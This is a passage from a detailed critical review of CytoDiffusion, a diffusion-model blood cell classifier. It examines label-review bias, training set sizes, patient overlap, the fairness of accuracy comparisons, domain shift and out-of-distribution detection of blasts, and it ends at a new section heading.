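The team used a version of CytoDiffusion to look for such errors. According to the preprint, the team split the 4,800 images into three parts, trained a model on two of them and applied it to the third, then repeated this until each image had a prediction from a model not trained on it. The predictions differed from the labels on the 816 images mentioned earlier, or 17%. The two experts who reviewed these images had not labelled them before. They changed 407 labels, about 8% of the 4,800.

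Nobody rechecked the other 3,984 labels. Some of them are probably wrong too, where the model and the expert made the same mistake. The review can't detect these errors, and in a later test they count in the model's favour.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are 1,000 images, each of which could plausibly be either of two cell types, and 100 of the labels are wrong. Two models each identify 90% of the cells correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the errors in the labels. Before any review, each model agrees with 820 labels, of which 810 are right and 10 are wrong.

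Reviewers now check the 180 images where the first model's prediction differs from the label. They correct the label in the 90 cases where it is wrong and leave it alone in the other 90, where the prediction is wrong. Ten wrong labels remain, all of which match the first model's predictions.

| | Model used for the review | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Score before the review | 82.0% | 82.0% |
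| Score after a flawless review | 91.0% | 89.2% |
| Score if reviewers also accept 20 of the first model's mistakes | 93.0% | 87.6% |

The first model gains a lead of 1.8 points even though the two are equally good and the reviewers made no mistakes. CytoDiffusion's published lead over the best discriminative model on CytoData is 1.5 points. The example probably exaggerates the effect. Real models tend to fail on the same difficult cells, so a rival's answers would also match many of the remaining wrong labels. The team also trained new models for the published tests, which won't repeat every mistake the review models made. Still, a lead this small on CytoData is weak evidence that CytoDiffusion is more accurate. The problem doesn't affect CytoDiffusion's scores on the public collections, because other groups labelled those images.

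A reviewer who sees that the model classified an ambiguous cell as a monocyte may lean towards that label. Each time this happens, the model's score rises and its rival's usually falls, as the last row of the table shows. The preprint does not report whether the reviewers saw the model's answer or the original label, or how they settled disagreements. They upheld the original label about half the time, so they weren't accepting whatever the model predicted.

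There is still a good case for the review. If the team had left the 407 labels unchanged, it would have trained and tested every model on them. In the example, the rival's score also moves much closer to its true accuracy. Having two experts check all 4,800 images would have taken 9,600 judgements instead of 1,632, and specialists' time is scarce. With little extra work, the team could have mixed in a random sample of images on which the model agreed with the label. This would have let the team estimate how many errors remained and kept the reviewers from knowing which labels were in doubt. Including images on which a discriminative model disagreed with the label would have reduced the advantage the review gave CytoDiffusion.

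Bodzas and colleagues did a similar check but found no wrong labels. They trained a small discriminative network on 40% of their images and tested it on the rest, and an expert reviewed all 530 images that it got wrong. The expert attributed the errors to the network, which had trouble with artefacts in the smears. The results of the two checks probably differ partly because this network was weaker. It worked on images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, so many of its mistakes may have been obvious. The Bodzas labels may also be cleaner, or a single reviewer may have been less willing to overrule them. The collection could still contain wrong labels, because here too nobody reviewed the images on which the classifier and the label agreed.

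### Was the system trained on half a million images?

Only the model used for the label review was trained on over half a million images, although the University of Cambridge gives that figure for the system.

The team built the starting model by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on equal parts of the unlabelled blood images and everyday photographs from ImageNet. They included the photographs so that the model would keep its ability to respond to class labels. This stage took 76,000 steps of 64 images each. If half of those were blood cells, the model trained on each blood image in the collection about four times, for a total of about 2.4 million viewings. The team then trained the three review models from this starting model, using the labelled images.

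For the published tests, Deltadahl and colleagues started from the public Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead. The blood cell image numbers below are calculated from the sizes of the collections and the proportions the team set aside for training.

| Model | Blood cell images used in training |
|---|---|
| Label review | Over half a million unlabelled, then up to 3,200 labelled |
| Accuracy and confidence on CytoData | About 3,500 |
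| Accuracy on Raabin-WBC | About 9,200 |
| Accuracy on Bodzas | About 11,200 |
| Accuracy on PBC | About 13,700 |
| Detection of blasts as unfamiliar cells (Bodzas) | About 7,700 |
| Small training sets | 10, 20 or 50 per class |
| Generation of artificial cells | 32,619 |

The largest labelled training set is about 6% of the size given in the press statement. The unlabelled images influenced the CytoData results only by helping the team decide which labels to check.

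The model that flagged blasts had trained on images of fewer than 8,000 blood cells, all from one hospital's collection. The statement therefore wrongly suggests that the system copes with rare cells and unfamiliar microscopes because it trained on an enormous range of blood. Its performance is more impressive given so little training data, but that data may not cover most of the variation in a large hospital's samples. Training on the full collection first might improve the results, but the article reports no test of this.

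### Cells from the same patient

A fair test of a medical classifier uses images from patients who were not in the training set. Cells from one smear share the same stain, thickness and lighting, and cells from one person can share a distinctive look. This is especially likely in leukaemia, because a patient's blasts descend from a single abnormal cell. If a patient's cells appear in both the training and test sets, a model can score well by recognising the patient or the slide, and its accuracy will drop on new patients.

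Deltadahl and colleagues report the proportions used to split the images, such as 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing on CytoData and Bodzas. They don't mention keeping each patient's images in the same subset. They could not have done so with the public PBC files, because Acevedo and colleagues gave every image a random number to remove any link to the donor. The Bodzas files don't identify the patient either, as they are sorted into folders by cell type and numbered in sequence.

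The risk differs between the collections. CytoData's labelled images come from a pool of 2,904 smears. If the team picked them at random, the training set would have an average of 1.2 images per smear, and about 70% of the test images would share a smear with at least one training image. One or two images give a model little opportunity to learn what a particular smear looks like. Bodzas has 16,027 images from only 78 patients, or about 205 each. With a random split, a typical test cell would share a patient with more than 140 training images. Near-perfect accuracy on Bodzas therefore calls for more caution than the same figure on CytoData.

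All the blasts in the Bodzas dataset come from smears of patients with leukaemia, so anything distinctive about how those smears were stained could help a model pick out the blasts. Bodzas and colleagues reduced this risk by including mature cells from patients with disease among the normal cells, though they don't say how many.

Patient overlap between the training and test sets mostly inflates the scores. It need not change which of the models trained by the team scores highest, because they all used the same split. Tests that use CytoData for training and images from Barcelona or Ostrava for testing avoid the problem, because the patients come from different hospitals in different countries.

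Other research on blood cells has faced the same gap. *Tens of images can suffice to train neural networks* used a leukaemia collection of 260 images, ten of which were duplicates. The images were crops from 108 larger photographs, some of which overlapped. The researchers contacted one of the collection's creators, but there was no detailed information on how many people the cells came from.

### How CytoData compares with a newer collection

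The University of Cambridge describes CytoData as the world's largest public dataset of blood smear images. Whether that is true depends on whether one counts images or labels. Shetab Boushehri, Kazeminia and colleagues published a collection from Munich in *A large expert-annotated single-cell peripheral blood dataset for hematological disease diagnostics* on 11 November 2025, eight days before the CytoDiffusion article appeared. According to their preprint of the same title, the collection contains more than 40,000 single-cell images, which experts from the Munich Leukemia Laboratory sorted into 18 classes.

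CytoData has up to 14 times as many images as that, but the Munich collection has at least eight times as many labelled images as CytoData and nearly twice as many classes. PBC, Bodzas and Raabin-WBC, all older, also have more than three times as many labelled images as CytoData. The Munich collection is therefore more useful for training an ordinary classifier or distinguishing finer types of cell.

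CytoData's expert confidence ratings let researchers study which cells people find difficult, and its artefacts make the task more like that of a working laboratory. The unlabelled images could help a model learn the general appearance of blood cells before it sees any labels, as in the label review. If the same six experts divided these images among themselves, each would have more than 92,000 to label.

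## Accuracy on standard tests, new equipment and small training sets

Deltadahl and colleagues tested CytoDiffusion's accuracy on these collections in three ways. The first test used images from the same source as the training images, the second used images from different equipment, and the third cut the training set to as few as ten images per class. In all three, the team compared CytoDiffusion with two general-purpose discriminative classifiers that it had trained itself. One, EfficientNetV2-M, is a convolutional network, which combines small neighbourhoods of pixels into larger and larger features. The other, ViT-B/16, is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and learns how they relate to one another.

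### Images from a familiar source

CytoDiffusion had the highest accuracy on three of the four collections. The numbers of mistakes in brackets are calculated from the accuracies and test set sizes.

| Collection | Test images | CytoDiffusion | EfficientNetV2-M | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CytoData | 1,000 | 0.8940 (106) | 0.8790 (121) | 0.8440 (156) |
| PBC | About 1,710 | 0.9935 (11) | 0.9913 (15) | 0.9819 (31) |
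| Bodzas | About 3,200 | 0.9965 (11) | 0.9943 (18) | 0.9889 (36) |
| Raabin-WBC (Test-A) | 4,339 | 0.9647 (153) | 0.9871 (56) | 0.9620 (165) |

CytoDiffusion leads EfficientNetV2-M by only four images on PBC and seven on Bodzas. Even if EfficientNetV2-M had misclassified the same 11 PBC images as CytoDiffusion and four more, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight.

On CytoData, the gap between the two models is 15 images out of 1,000. That gap would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if both models misclassified at least about 85 of the 106 images that CytoDiffusion got wrong. The article gives one accuracy per model for these tests, with no range from repeated training runs. The label review described earlier may also have favoured CytoDiffusion in the CytoData comparison.

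The way researchers count errors can change a score by more than gaps of this size. In the preprint, a network by Fırat led on PBC with 99.72%, ahead of CytoDiffusion's 99.35%. The journal article lists Fırat's network at 98.89%. Both figures probably describe the same results, counted differently. With eight classes, one can score a model on eight yes-or-no questions per image, such as "is this a basophil?", and the model gets two of them wrong whenever it misclassifies an image. A model that classifies 98.89% of images correctly therefore answers 99.72% of the questions correctly.

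On Raabin-WBC, CytoDiffusion came seventh of the ten models that Deltadahl and colleagues list. The collection's creators had reached an accuracy of 0.9917, or about 36 mistakes. CytoDiffusion was much closer to the top on balanced accuracy, with 0.980 against 0.984 for the best model. It was weaker on precision, the share of cells assigned to a class that belong there, averaging 0.927 over the classes compared with 0.990 for the creators' model.

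The assumption that all classes are equally common could explain this, because it lets a few misclassified images from a large class greatly lower the precision for a small one. The largest class in the Raabin-WBC test set has 2,660 images and the smallest has 89, a ratio of 30 to 1. On CytoData, where the ratio is 14 to 1, CytoDiffusion again had slightly lower precision than EfficientNetV2-M (0.850 against 0.861) but clearly higher balanced accuracy (0.898 against 0.853). On PBC, where the ratio is less than 3 to 1, it scored higher on both measures.

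CytoDiffusion's lead in balanced accuracy on CytoData is the most robust of these results. For the preprint, the team tested on the whole labelled collection, using four models that each classified a different quarter. CytoDiffusion led by only 0.7 percentage points in plain accuracy (86.5% against 85.7%) but by 4.6 points in balanced accuracy (85.3% against 80.7%), which is about the same as its balanced-accuracy lead in the published test.

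It is less clear that the generative method produced this advantage. Developers can also shift a discriminative model towards rare classes by giving errors on those classes more weight during training. The preprint's description of how the rival models were trained mentions no such weighting. Those models may therefore have favoured common classes simply because their training data contained more examples of them, and this standard adjustment might have narrowed the gap.

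### New microscopes, cameras and stains

For domain shift, the team used four pairings of training and test images.

| Training images | Test images | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Raabin-WBC | Raabin-WBC Test-B | Microscope and camera |
| Raabin-WBC | LISC | Microscope, camera and stain; lower resolution |
| CytoData | PBC | Hospital; an earlier CellaVision model |
| CytoData | Bodzas | Hospital and microscope; manual staining; different zoom |

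CytoDiffusion was the most accurate model on all four, according to Deltadahl and colleagues. The preprint gives the mean and standard deviation of balanced accuracy over five training runs for the two Raabin-WBC pairings.

| Model | Test-B | LISC |
|---|---|---|
| CytoDiffusion | 98.39% ± 0.34 | 85.85% ± 2.66 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 96.91% ± 2.24 | 74.38% ± 4.87 |
| ViT-B/16 | 96.75% ± 2.94 | 62.28% ± 14.47 |

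The domain-shift figures in the published abstract, 0.854 against 0.738, almost certainly come from LISC too. The preprint's abstract used the LISC result, and the published figures are very close to it. The small difference could be due to a switch from balanced to plain accuracy, which is how the published abstract labels the figures.

LISC has only 257 images, so the gap between the two models amounts to about 30 cells. That is still too large to be due to chance, because each model's score varied by a few points between training runs, and a chance difference of more than about seven points would be rare with 257 images. EfficientNetV2-M was also a respectable baseline, since the best earlier method in the preprint's comparison scored 70.8% on LISC.

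In the preprint, CytoDiffusion's balanced accuracy fell 12 points, from 97.9% on the familiar Raabin-WBC images of Test-A to 85.9% on the LISC images, which came from new equipment. EfficientNetV2-M fell 24 points, from 98.4% to 74.4%. Part of each fall may come from the smaller images, 224 × 224 pixels, that the team used for the LISC test. CytoDiffusion still got about one LISC cell in seven wrong, although the task was only to sort mature white cells into the five main types. A laboratory could not use it on such images without further training or close checking.

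On Test-B, the 1.5-point gap is smaller than the variation in EfficientNetV2-M's own scores. CytoDiffusion's advantage there is that its results hardly changed between training runs, whereas a laboratory that trained one of the rival models once might have got a good version or a poor one.

The CytoData pairings are closer to clinical use because they include immature cells. Only the Bodzas pairing tests blasts on new equipment. The team knew that the Bodzas images had a different magnification, so they enlarged the training images by random factors of up to 2.2. This is reasonable, since a hospital knows the magnification of its own microscope, but it means the test measures how CytoDiffusion handles a change its developers had prepared for. All the models, including the rivals, were also trained with random colour changes, which prepared them for new stains.

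### Ten, 20 or 50 images per class

For the third test, Deltadahl and colleagues drew 10, 20 or 50 images per class at random from the training sets of CytoData, Raabin-WBC, PBC and Bodzas. They repeated each draw five times and trained all three models on the same images. They report that CytoDiffusion beat the other two on all four collections, by the widest margin with 10 images per class.

The abstract reports balanced accuracies of 96.2% for CytoDiffusion and 92.4% for the best rival, but doesn't specify the image collection or the number of images. The figures can't come from CytoData, where CytoDiffusion reached only 89.8% with the full training set. They give CytoDiffusion half its rival's error rate, 3.8% against 7.6%. Its lead was much smaller in the preprint, which covered only PBC and gave corresponding figures of 95.88% and 94.95%.

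The absolute scores are impressive for models trained on 50 images per PBC class, or 400 in all, about 3% of the normal training set. But the team also used many more labelled images to decide when to stop training. They saved each model at regular intervals and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set, which held more than 8,000 labelled images in the preprint. The published account doesn't mention a smaller validation set for this test. A laboratory with only ten labelled examples of a rare cell would have little basis for deciding when to stop training, and its results would probably be worse. The large validation set doesn't necessarily favour CytoDiffusion over its rivals, because the team chose the versions of the rival models in the same way.

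The amount of training was less even. With ten images per class, CytoDiffusion trained for up to 30,000 steps of ten images each, so on CytoData's ten classes it trained on each image up to 3,000 times. The preprint gives the rivals 50 passes through their training images, so they trained on each image 50 times if that setting also applied here. CytoDiffusion needs more passes because each one covers a single noise level for each image, while a discriminative model soon learns little more from images it already classifies confidently. Even so, a model trained on so few images may need different settings from one trained on thousands, and the published methods don't describe any separate tuning of the rivals for small sets.

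Diffusion models can also help with scarce data by generating extra training images for ordinary classifiers. Carreras Boada, Umer and Marr (2025) did this in *CytoDiff*, which is a separate system from CytoDiffusion. They adapted Stable Diffusion 2.1 with up to 16 real images per class and added 5,000 artificial images per class to a collection of 18,365 real ones in 15 classes. Accuracy rose from 27% to 78% with ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and from 62% to 77% with CLIP, a general model that matches images to text.

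The first gain looks inflated by a poor starting point. Without artificial images, ResNet-50 recognised only three of the 15 classes, and a better-trained version would have left less room for improvement. The approach is still attractive in practice because the slow diffusion model generates the images before the laboratory receives any samples, and the classifier then needs only one pass per cell. Deltadahl and colleagues did not test whether competing models trained with such images would have matched CytoDiffusion.

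### Was the comparison fair?

As noted earlier, CytoDiffusion had a head start over its ImageNet-trained rivals, because Stable Diffusion had already learned from far more pictures.

Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) provide some evidence on whether broader training helps with blood cells. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, they compared 15 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called features. They left each encoder unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its features, using PBC images of the five main types of white cell. They then tested the classifier on Raabin-WBC and two collections from Munich. Their main measure was macro-F1, which combines precision and sensitivity for each class and averages the results across classes. The encoders below had no special training on blood.

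| Encoder | Earlier training | Munich University Hospital | Munich Leukemia Laboratory | Raabin-WBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 0.616 | 0.571 | 0.439 |
| CLIP-L/14 | Captioned pictures from the web | 0.557 | 0.568 | 0.290 |
| DINOv2-B | A very large image collection, without labels | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |

The encoders pretrained on broader data did not consistently outperform the one pretrained only on ImageNet. This makes it less likely that Stable Diffusion's pretraining explains all of CytoDiffusion's advantage, but the evidence is not conclusive because Deltadahl and colleagues retrained their networks on blood cells. A cleaner test would compare CytoDiffusion with Stable Diffusion's own network retrained as a discriminative classifier, because both would have the same pretraining but use different methods.

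The models may also have differed in how they handled the test images. CytoDiffusion alters the image at random during classification and averages its errors over many rounds. A discriminative model can also benefit from averaging its answers over several altered copies of an image. According to the preprint, the team kept the alterations "consistent" for the discriminative models, but this statement appears in the description of their training, which does not indicate that they averaged over altered copies at test time. Testing a discriminative model on 20 altered copies of each image would have taken little computation and shown how much of CytoDiffusion's lead comes from averaging.

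The most important model missing from the comparison is DinoBloom, a family of encoders published in 2024 and trained without labels on about 380,000 images of blood and bone marrow cells. A laboratory can train a small classifier on DinoBloom's features with few labelled images, and learning from little data is also an advantage claimed for CytoDiffusion. The PBC dataset would be a good test because DinoBloom was not trained on it.

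*Illusion of competence*, a study of how well AI models explain their diagnoses, includes such a test of DinoBloom on PBC. With 10, 50 and 100 training images per class, DinoBloom's F1 scores, weighted by class size, were 0.79, 0.86 and 0.87. These scores don't show whether DinoBloom or CytoDiffusion would do better on the same task. CytoDiffusion's scores are much higher, but they use a different measure and come from an easier task. DinoBloom had to distinguish finer classes, such as myelocytes and metamyelocytes, two neighbouring stages of the same developing cell, and most of its errors involved similar classes like these.

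Other results suggest that a specialised encoder has less of an advantage when the models it is compared with are also retrained. Zamora, Zuniga and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Vision Foundation Models for Robust Leukemia Cell Classification*, trained models on 122,167 images from four collections to tell leukaemic cells from others. They tested the models on 260 images from a fifth collection, half of them leukaemic. With the encoders unchanged, DinoBloom got 89% right and CLIP 63%. After the team adjusted a small part of each encoder, DinoBloom reached 93% and CLIP 91%, a difference of five cells. Because Deltadahl and colleagues retrained EfficientNetV2-M and ViT-B/16 on blood cells, leaving DinoBloom out of their comparison may have mattered less than the scores of unchanged encoders suggest. It probably mattered most with ten images per class, because there was little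 data for retraining.

### Newer classifiers and the move between laboratories

None of these newer studies includes CytoDiffusion, but they help in interpreting its scores. Sharma and Tapadiva found that results on familiar images poorly predict results elsewhere. On PBC, all 15 encoders scored between 0.98 and 0.997. On the other collections, their scores were 34% to 72% lower, and their ranking changed. The largest DinoBloom encoder in the study came first on PBC but tenth on images from the Munich Leukemia Laboratory. RedDino, an encoder designed for red blood cells, scored highest on the Munich images.

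CytoDiffusion's score of 0.854 on LISC, compared with 0.45 for the best encoder on Raabin-WBC, doesn't show that it copes better with new equipment. The two studies used different images and measures, and Sharma and Tapadiva retrained no encoders in their main test. EfficientNetV2-M reached 0.738 on LISC after retraining, so much of the difference must come from the set-up.

The new equipment caused one-sided errors. Using features from a medium-sized DinoBloom encoder, the classifier labelled 57% of lymphocytes from the Munich Leukemia Laboratory as neutrophils and only 16% correctly, compared with 82% correct using features from DINOv2-B. The classifiers' stated confidence was also unreliable on the new collections. It differed from their accuracy by an average of 35 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points on familiar images, mostly because they were too confident.

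Sharma and Tapadiva traced part of the problem to the features. A simple classifier using them could identify which of the four collections an image came from 99.7% of the time, but the cell type only 89% of the time. DinoBloom's features barely changed under simulated stains, yet its performance collapsed on real images from another laboratory. Random colour changes in training, of the kind Deltadahl and colleagues used, may therefore offer less protection than hoped.

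Training on images from more than one laboratory improved a DINOv2 encoder. When Sharma and Tapadiva retrained it on labelled images from Munich University Hospital, its score on that hospital's images rose from 0.50 to 0.78. Its score on images from the Munich Leukemia Laboratory, which it had not seen, rose from 0.61 to 0.76. Deltadahl and colleagues trained CytoDiffusion on one collection at a time in their domain-shift tests, so it might also improve with a second.

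A laboratory can also adapt a classifier to its own equipment without labels, by shifting and rescaling the features to match its own images. The basic version of this method lowered the score when most of the cells were neutrophils, as in ordinary blood, because it treated the mix of cells as an effect of the equipment. A version that gave each predicted cell type equal weight raised the score by 0.06 on average.

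Zamora and colleagues found a more extreme failure in models trained to separate two kinds of leukaemia, acute lymphoblastic and acute myeloid. On randomly chosen test images from the training collections, all three encoders gave at least 99.97% accuracy. On images from other collections, the classifier using DinoBloom recognised none of the 130 lymphoblastic cells, but its accuracy was still 96% because 3,294 of the 3,424 test cells were myeloid. Each kind of leukaemia in the training data came from a single source, and the lymphoblastic images had an artificial background, which the models had evidently learned to recognise. Near-perfect scores within one collection, such as CytoDiffusion's 0.9965 on Bodzas, therefore need to be checked on images from other collections before they count as evidence that a model recognises the cells themselves.

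Scores also fall when the training and test sets contain different patients and when the cell classes are finer. *WBCBench 2026* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with 55,012 images from 493 patients at one institution. No patient appeared in both sets, and the organisers blurred, darkened or otherwise degraded many images. The best of the 101 teams that submitted results reached a macro-F1 of 0.777 over 13 classes, compared with 0.635 for a standard ResNet-50. The winners combined DinoBloom with two general encoders, but the runners-up scored 0.771 without DinoBloom.

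The averages combine very different scores for different cell types. Among the ten best entries, the mean F1 was 0.98 for mature neutrophils, 0.87 for blasts, 0.50 for promyelocytes (an early stage of granulocyte) and 0.42 for band neutrophils, which are not quite mature. CytoData groups several of these immature stages into one class, and Deltadahl and colleagues merged mature and band neutrophils in the Bodzas collection. CytoDiffusion's published scores therefore don't cover some of the hardest distinctions a haematologist has to make.

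Muminov and Pham (2025), in *CytoDINO*, had the same difficulty with bone marrow cells. They adapted DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, to sort these cells into 21 classes, and in training they tripled the penalty for classifying a dangerous cell as normal. Their model's weighted F1 was 88.2%, compared with 85.7% for the best DinoBloom encoder, though they adjusted their own encoder and the DinoBloom figures came from unchanged ones. The model most often confused band and mature neutrophils.

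CytoDINO also classified 86.3% of the Raabin-WBC Test-A images correctly without any training on that collection. CytoDiffusion scored 96.5% on the same images, but it had trained on about 9,200 other Raabin-WBC images, so the comparison isn't fair. CytoDiffusion's 85.4% on LISC is a closer comparison, because those images also came from equipment that was new to the model. But CytoDINO had also trained on marrow cells and was tested on blood cells, and the test images were different, so the similar percentages don't mean that the two systems are equally robust.

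General-purpose chatbots that accept images could also compete with CytoDiffusion. In *Illusion of competence*, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.22 on the finer PBC classes without extra training. It scored 0.55 after training on ten images per class and 0.74 after training on 100, still below DinoBloom's 0.79 with ten. OpenAI and its competitors have released several generations of stronger models since GPT-4o came out in 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to how well chatbots could classify blood cells in late 2026.

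## Finding cell types the model has never seen

In all these accuracy tests, the model had trained on every cell type it was asked to identify. The leukaemia claim comes from a different experiment, in which Deltadahl and colleagues removed the blasts from the Bodzas images before training and then put them in the test set. The model had no blast class to choose, so it could succeed only by flagging those cells as unfamiliar.

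The team withheld 5,036 blasts in Bodzas, 1,513 erythroblasts in PBC and 191 erythroblasts in CytoData from training. The remaining Bodzas classes were neutrophils, eosinophils, basophils, lymphocytes, monocytes and erythroblasts. According to the preprint of *Deep Generative Classification of Blood Cell Morphology*, which covers only Bodzas and PBC, the team set aside 20% of the remaining images for testing and added every withheld cell to the test set. The Bodzas test set therefore had about 2,200 cells from the six remaining classes, and about 70% of its images were blasts.

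### The normality score

CytoDiffusion flags a cell when its normality score falls below a cut-off. According to the preprint, the software computes the score from the noise-prediction errors for each class:

1. Divide each error by the mean error for that image.
2. Average the gaps between the smallest error and each of the others.
3. Subtract the average gap among those other errors.

Here are two invented cells and four classes. The mean error is 1.00 in both cases, so step 1 changes nothing.

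| | Clear cell | Unclear cell |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 0.80, 1.05, 1.07, 1.08 | 0.95, 0.98, 1.02, 1.05 |
| Gaps from the smallest error | 0.25, 0.27, 0.28 | 0.03, 0.07, 0.10 |
| Average of these gaps | 0.267 | 0.067 |
| Gaps among the other errors | 0.02, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.04, 0.07, 0.03 |
| Average of these gaps | 0.020 | 0.047 |
| Normality score | 0.247 | 0.020 |

With a cut-off of 0.10, the system would accept the clear cell and flag the unclear one. (The confidence score, by contrast, uses only the two smallest errors.)

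The normality score measures whether one class stands out from the rest, not how probable the image is. If all four of the clear cell's errors were ten times as large, every class would fit the image far worse. The score would still be 0.247, because step 1 removes the difference in scale.

The system can therefore accept a cell of an unseen type if it closely resembles one known type. Suppose the clear cell is a lymphoblast, an immature lymphocyte, and the error of 0.80 belongs to the lymphocyte class. The lymphoblast fits that class imperfectly but much better than the others, so the system accepts it as a lymphocyte. It could also accept the cancerous cells of chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, which look much like mature lymphocytes.

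A familiar cell can also get a low score if it lies between two known types. Errors of 0.85, 0.87, 1.13 and 1.15 give a score of 0.013, which is lower than the unclear cell's, even though two classes fit the image well. A flag can therefore mean that a cell is ambiguous rather than new. A haematologist might want to see both kinds of cell, but they need different responses.

### Why likelihood alone is a poor guide

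An apparently simpler method, flagging any image to which the model assigns a low likelihood, can fail badly. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed this with a generative model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things like dogs, trucks and horses. The model gave photographs of house numbers a higher likelihood than new photographs of the kind it had trained on.

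Bits per dimension measures likelihood as the average number of bits needed to encode each number in an image, with fewer bits meaning a higher likelihood. For a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, new CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits and images of house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image contains 3,072 numbers, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave a higher likelihood to handwritten digits, at 1.833 bits compared with 2.958 for clothing. The problem appeared in three families of generative model, but a model trained on house numbers did not give a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs.

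None of those models was a diffusion model, but *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) found that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 also assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers.

One explanation is that simple images are easy to predict. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the failure is most common when the new images are simpler than the training images. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, give a precise version for an ideal diffusion model that estimates the clean image. They split the difference in average error between unfamiliar and familiar images into two parts:

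extra error on unfamiliar images = difference in how hard the images are to denoise + penalty for using the wrong model

The penalty is never negative, but the difference in difficulty is negative when the unfamiliar images are easier to denoise. If that difference outweighs the penalty, the model makes smaller errors on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) addressed the problem by testing whether an image's likelihood is typical instead of whether it is high. If a weighted coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. But real sequences contain about 600 heads, so a run of 1,000 should raise suspicion. Similarly, a likelihood far above the usual range can be a sign that an image is unfamiliar. The test detected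 the unfamiliar images in several of the cases where plain likelihood had failed.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists other responses, including likelihood ratios and corrections for image complexity. A likelihood ratio compares the likelihoods that two models assign to the same image, so features that affect both equally cancel out.

CytoDiffusion's normality score works in a similar way. Every class is tested on the same image with the same noise, so a plain background cannot by itself make one class stand out. This protects the score from the crudest form of the failure that Nalisnick and colleagues found, but not completely. If a simpler image lowers every error in the clear cell's column by 0.50, the gaps between the errors stay the same but the mean error halves, so the score doubles to 0.493 and the simpler image looks more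 normal.

Comparing the classes also ignores how well the best class fits in absolute terms. The article reports no typicality check, but a laboratory could add one that flags a cell whose smallest error is unusually high or low for its predicted class.

### How well CytoDiffusion found the withheld cells

On the Bodzas dataset, CytoDiffusion had a sensitivity of 0.905 and a specificity of 0.962. It missed about 480 of the 5,036 blasts and wrongly flagged about 80 of the 2,200 familiar cells. ViT-B/16, the only other model in this experiment, had a sensitivity of 0.281 and missed about 3,600 blasts. *Smarter Digital Morphology Triage* (2026), a report in the trade magazine The Pathologist, correctly described blasts as a class left out of training.

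The preprint gives the AUCs for two of the collections:

| Withheld cells | CytoDiffusion | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Blasts, Bodzas | 0.982 | 0.698 |
| Erythroblasts, PBC | 0.990 | 0.918 |

The published abstract reports 0.990 against 0.916 without naming the collection. They nearly match the preprint's figures for erythroblasts in PBC, so the abstract's result for unfamiliar cells probably isn't about blasts or leukaemia. CytoDiffusion's lead over the ViT was much larger for blasts.

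Deltadahl and colleagues report that CytoDiffusion was more sensitive than the ViT for erythroblasts in both PBC and CytoData, and that its specificity stayed high. The CytoData result is less precise because it rests on 191 withheld cells, so each cell changes the sensitivity by about half a percentage point.

#### The choice of cut-off

The team doesn't explain in the article's methods section how it chose the cut-off. A laboratory could set one using familiar cells alone, for example by flagging the 4% of validation images with the lowest scores, but it couldn't use the scores of a cell type it had never seen. If the team chose the cut-off after looking at the blasts' scores, a laboratory might get a worse balance between missed blasts and false flags.

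The AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so it helps in judging the ViT's low sensitivity, which the main text gives without the matching specificity. If the ViT's scores for blasts and for familiar cells both followed bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.698 would mean it had to flag about 72% of the familiar cells to catch 90.5% of the blasts. The ViT's score therefore detected blasts poorly at any useful cut-off.

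#### The missing rivals

The ViT's result doesn't show that discriminative models in general are poor at detecting unseen cell types. The team left EfficientNetV2-M out of this test, although it had been more accurate than the ViT on all four collections. The team also evaluated the ViT using a score designed for CytoDiffusion, replacing the noise-prediction errors with the ViT's raw class scores. These can be negative and can average close to zero, so dividing them by their mean could make the result erratic. The preprint doesn't specify whether the team did this.

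Researchers have developed many detectors for discriminative models, but the article reports no test of them. Ding and colleagues name several, some of which use the classifier's outputs. Others measure only how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. The nearest-neighbour method, for example, compares an image with the most similar ones in the training set.

Nearest-neighbour detection depends heavily on how the encoder learned its features. Ding and colleagues tested it on four unfamiliar image collections, using everyday photographs from ImageNet as the familiar images. The average AUC was 0.67 with the MAE encoder and 0.93 with DINOv2, although both are vision transformers of similar size trained without labels. The obvious comparison for CytoDiffusion is therefore a nearest-neighbour detector with a strong encoder, such as DINOv2 or the blood-cell encoder DinoBloom.

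Ding and colleagues also trained a diffusion model on DINOv2's features instead of on the images. Its likelihoods matched the nearest-neighbour method's average AUC of 0.93. Likelihood can therefore work when the features group images by content instead of by colour and texture.

Detectors for diffusion models have improved too. Javid and colleagues combine the reconstruction error with a measure of how strongly the network's internal features respond to small changes in the image. Across 12 pairs of image collections, this raised the average AUC to 0.897, from 0.838 for the best earlier method they tested. Closely related collections remained difficult. The AUC was only 0.657 when the familiar collection was CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and the unfamiliar one was CIFAR-10. An unseen type of white cell may be similarly hard to distinguish from known ones, though CytoDiffusion uses class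 labels and these detectors did not.

#### A harder result on blood cells

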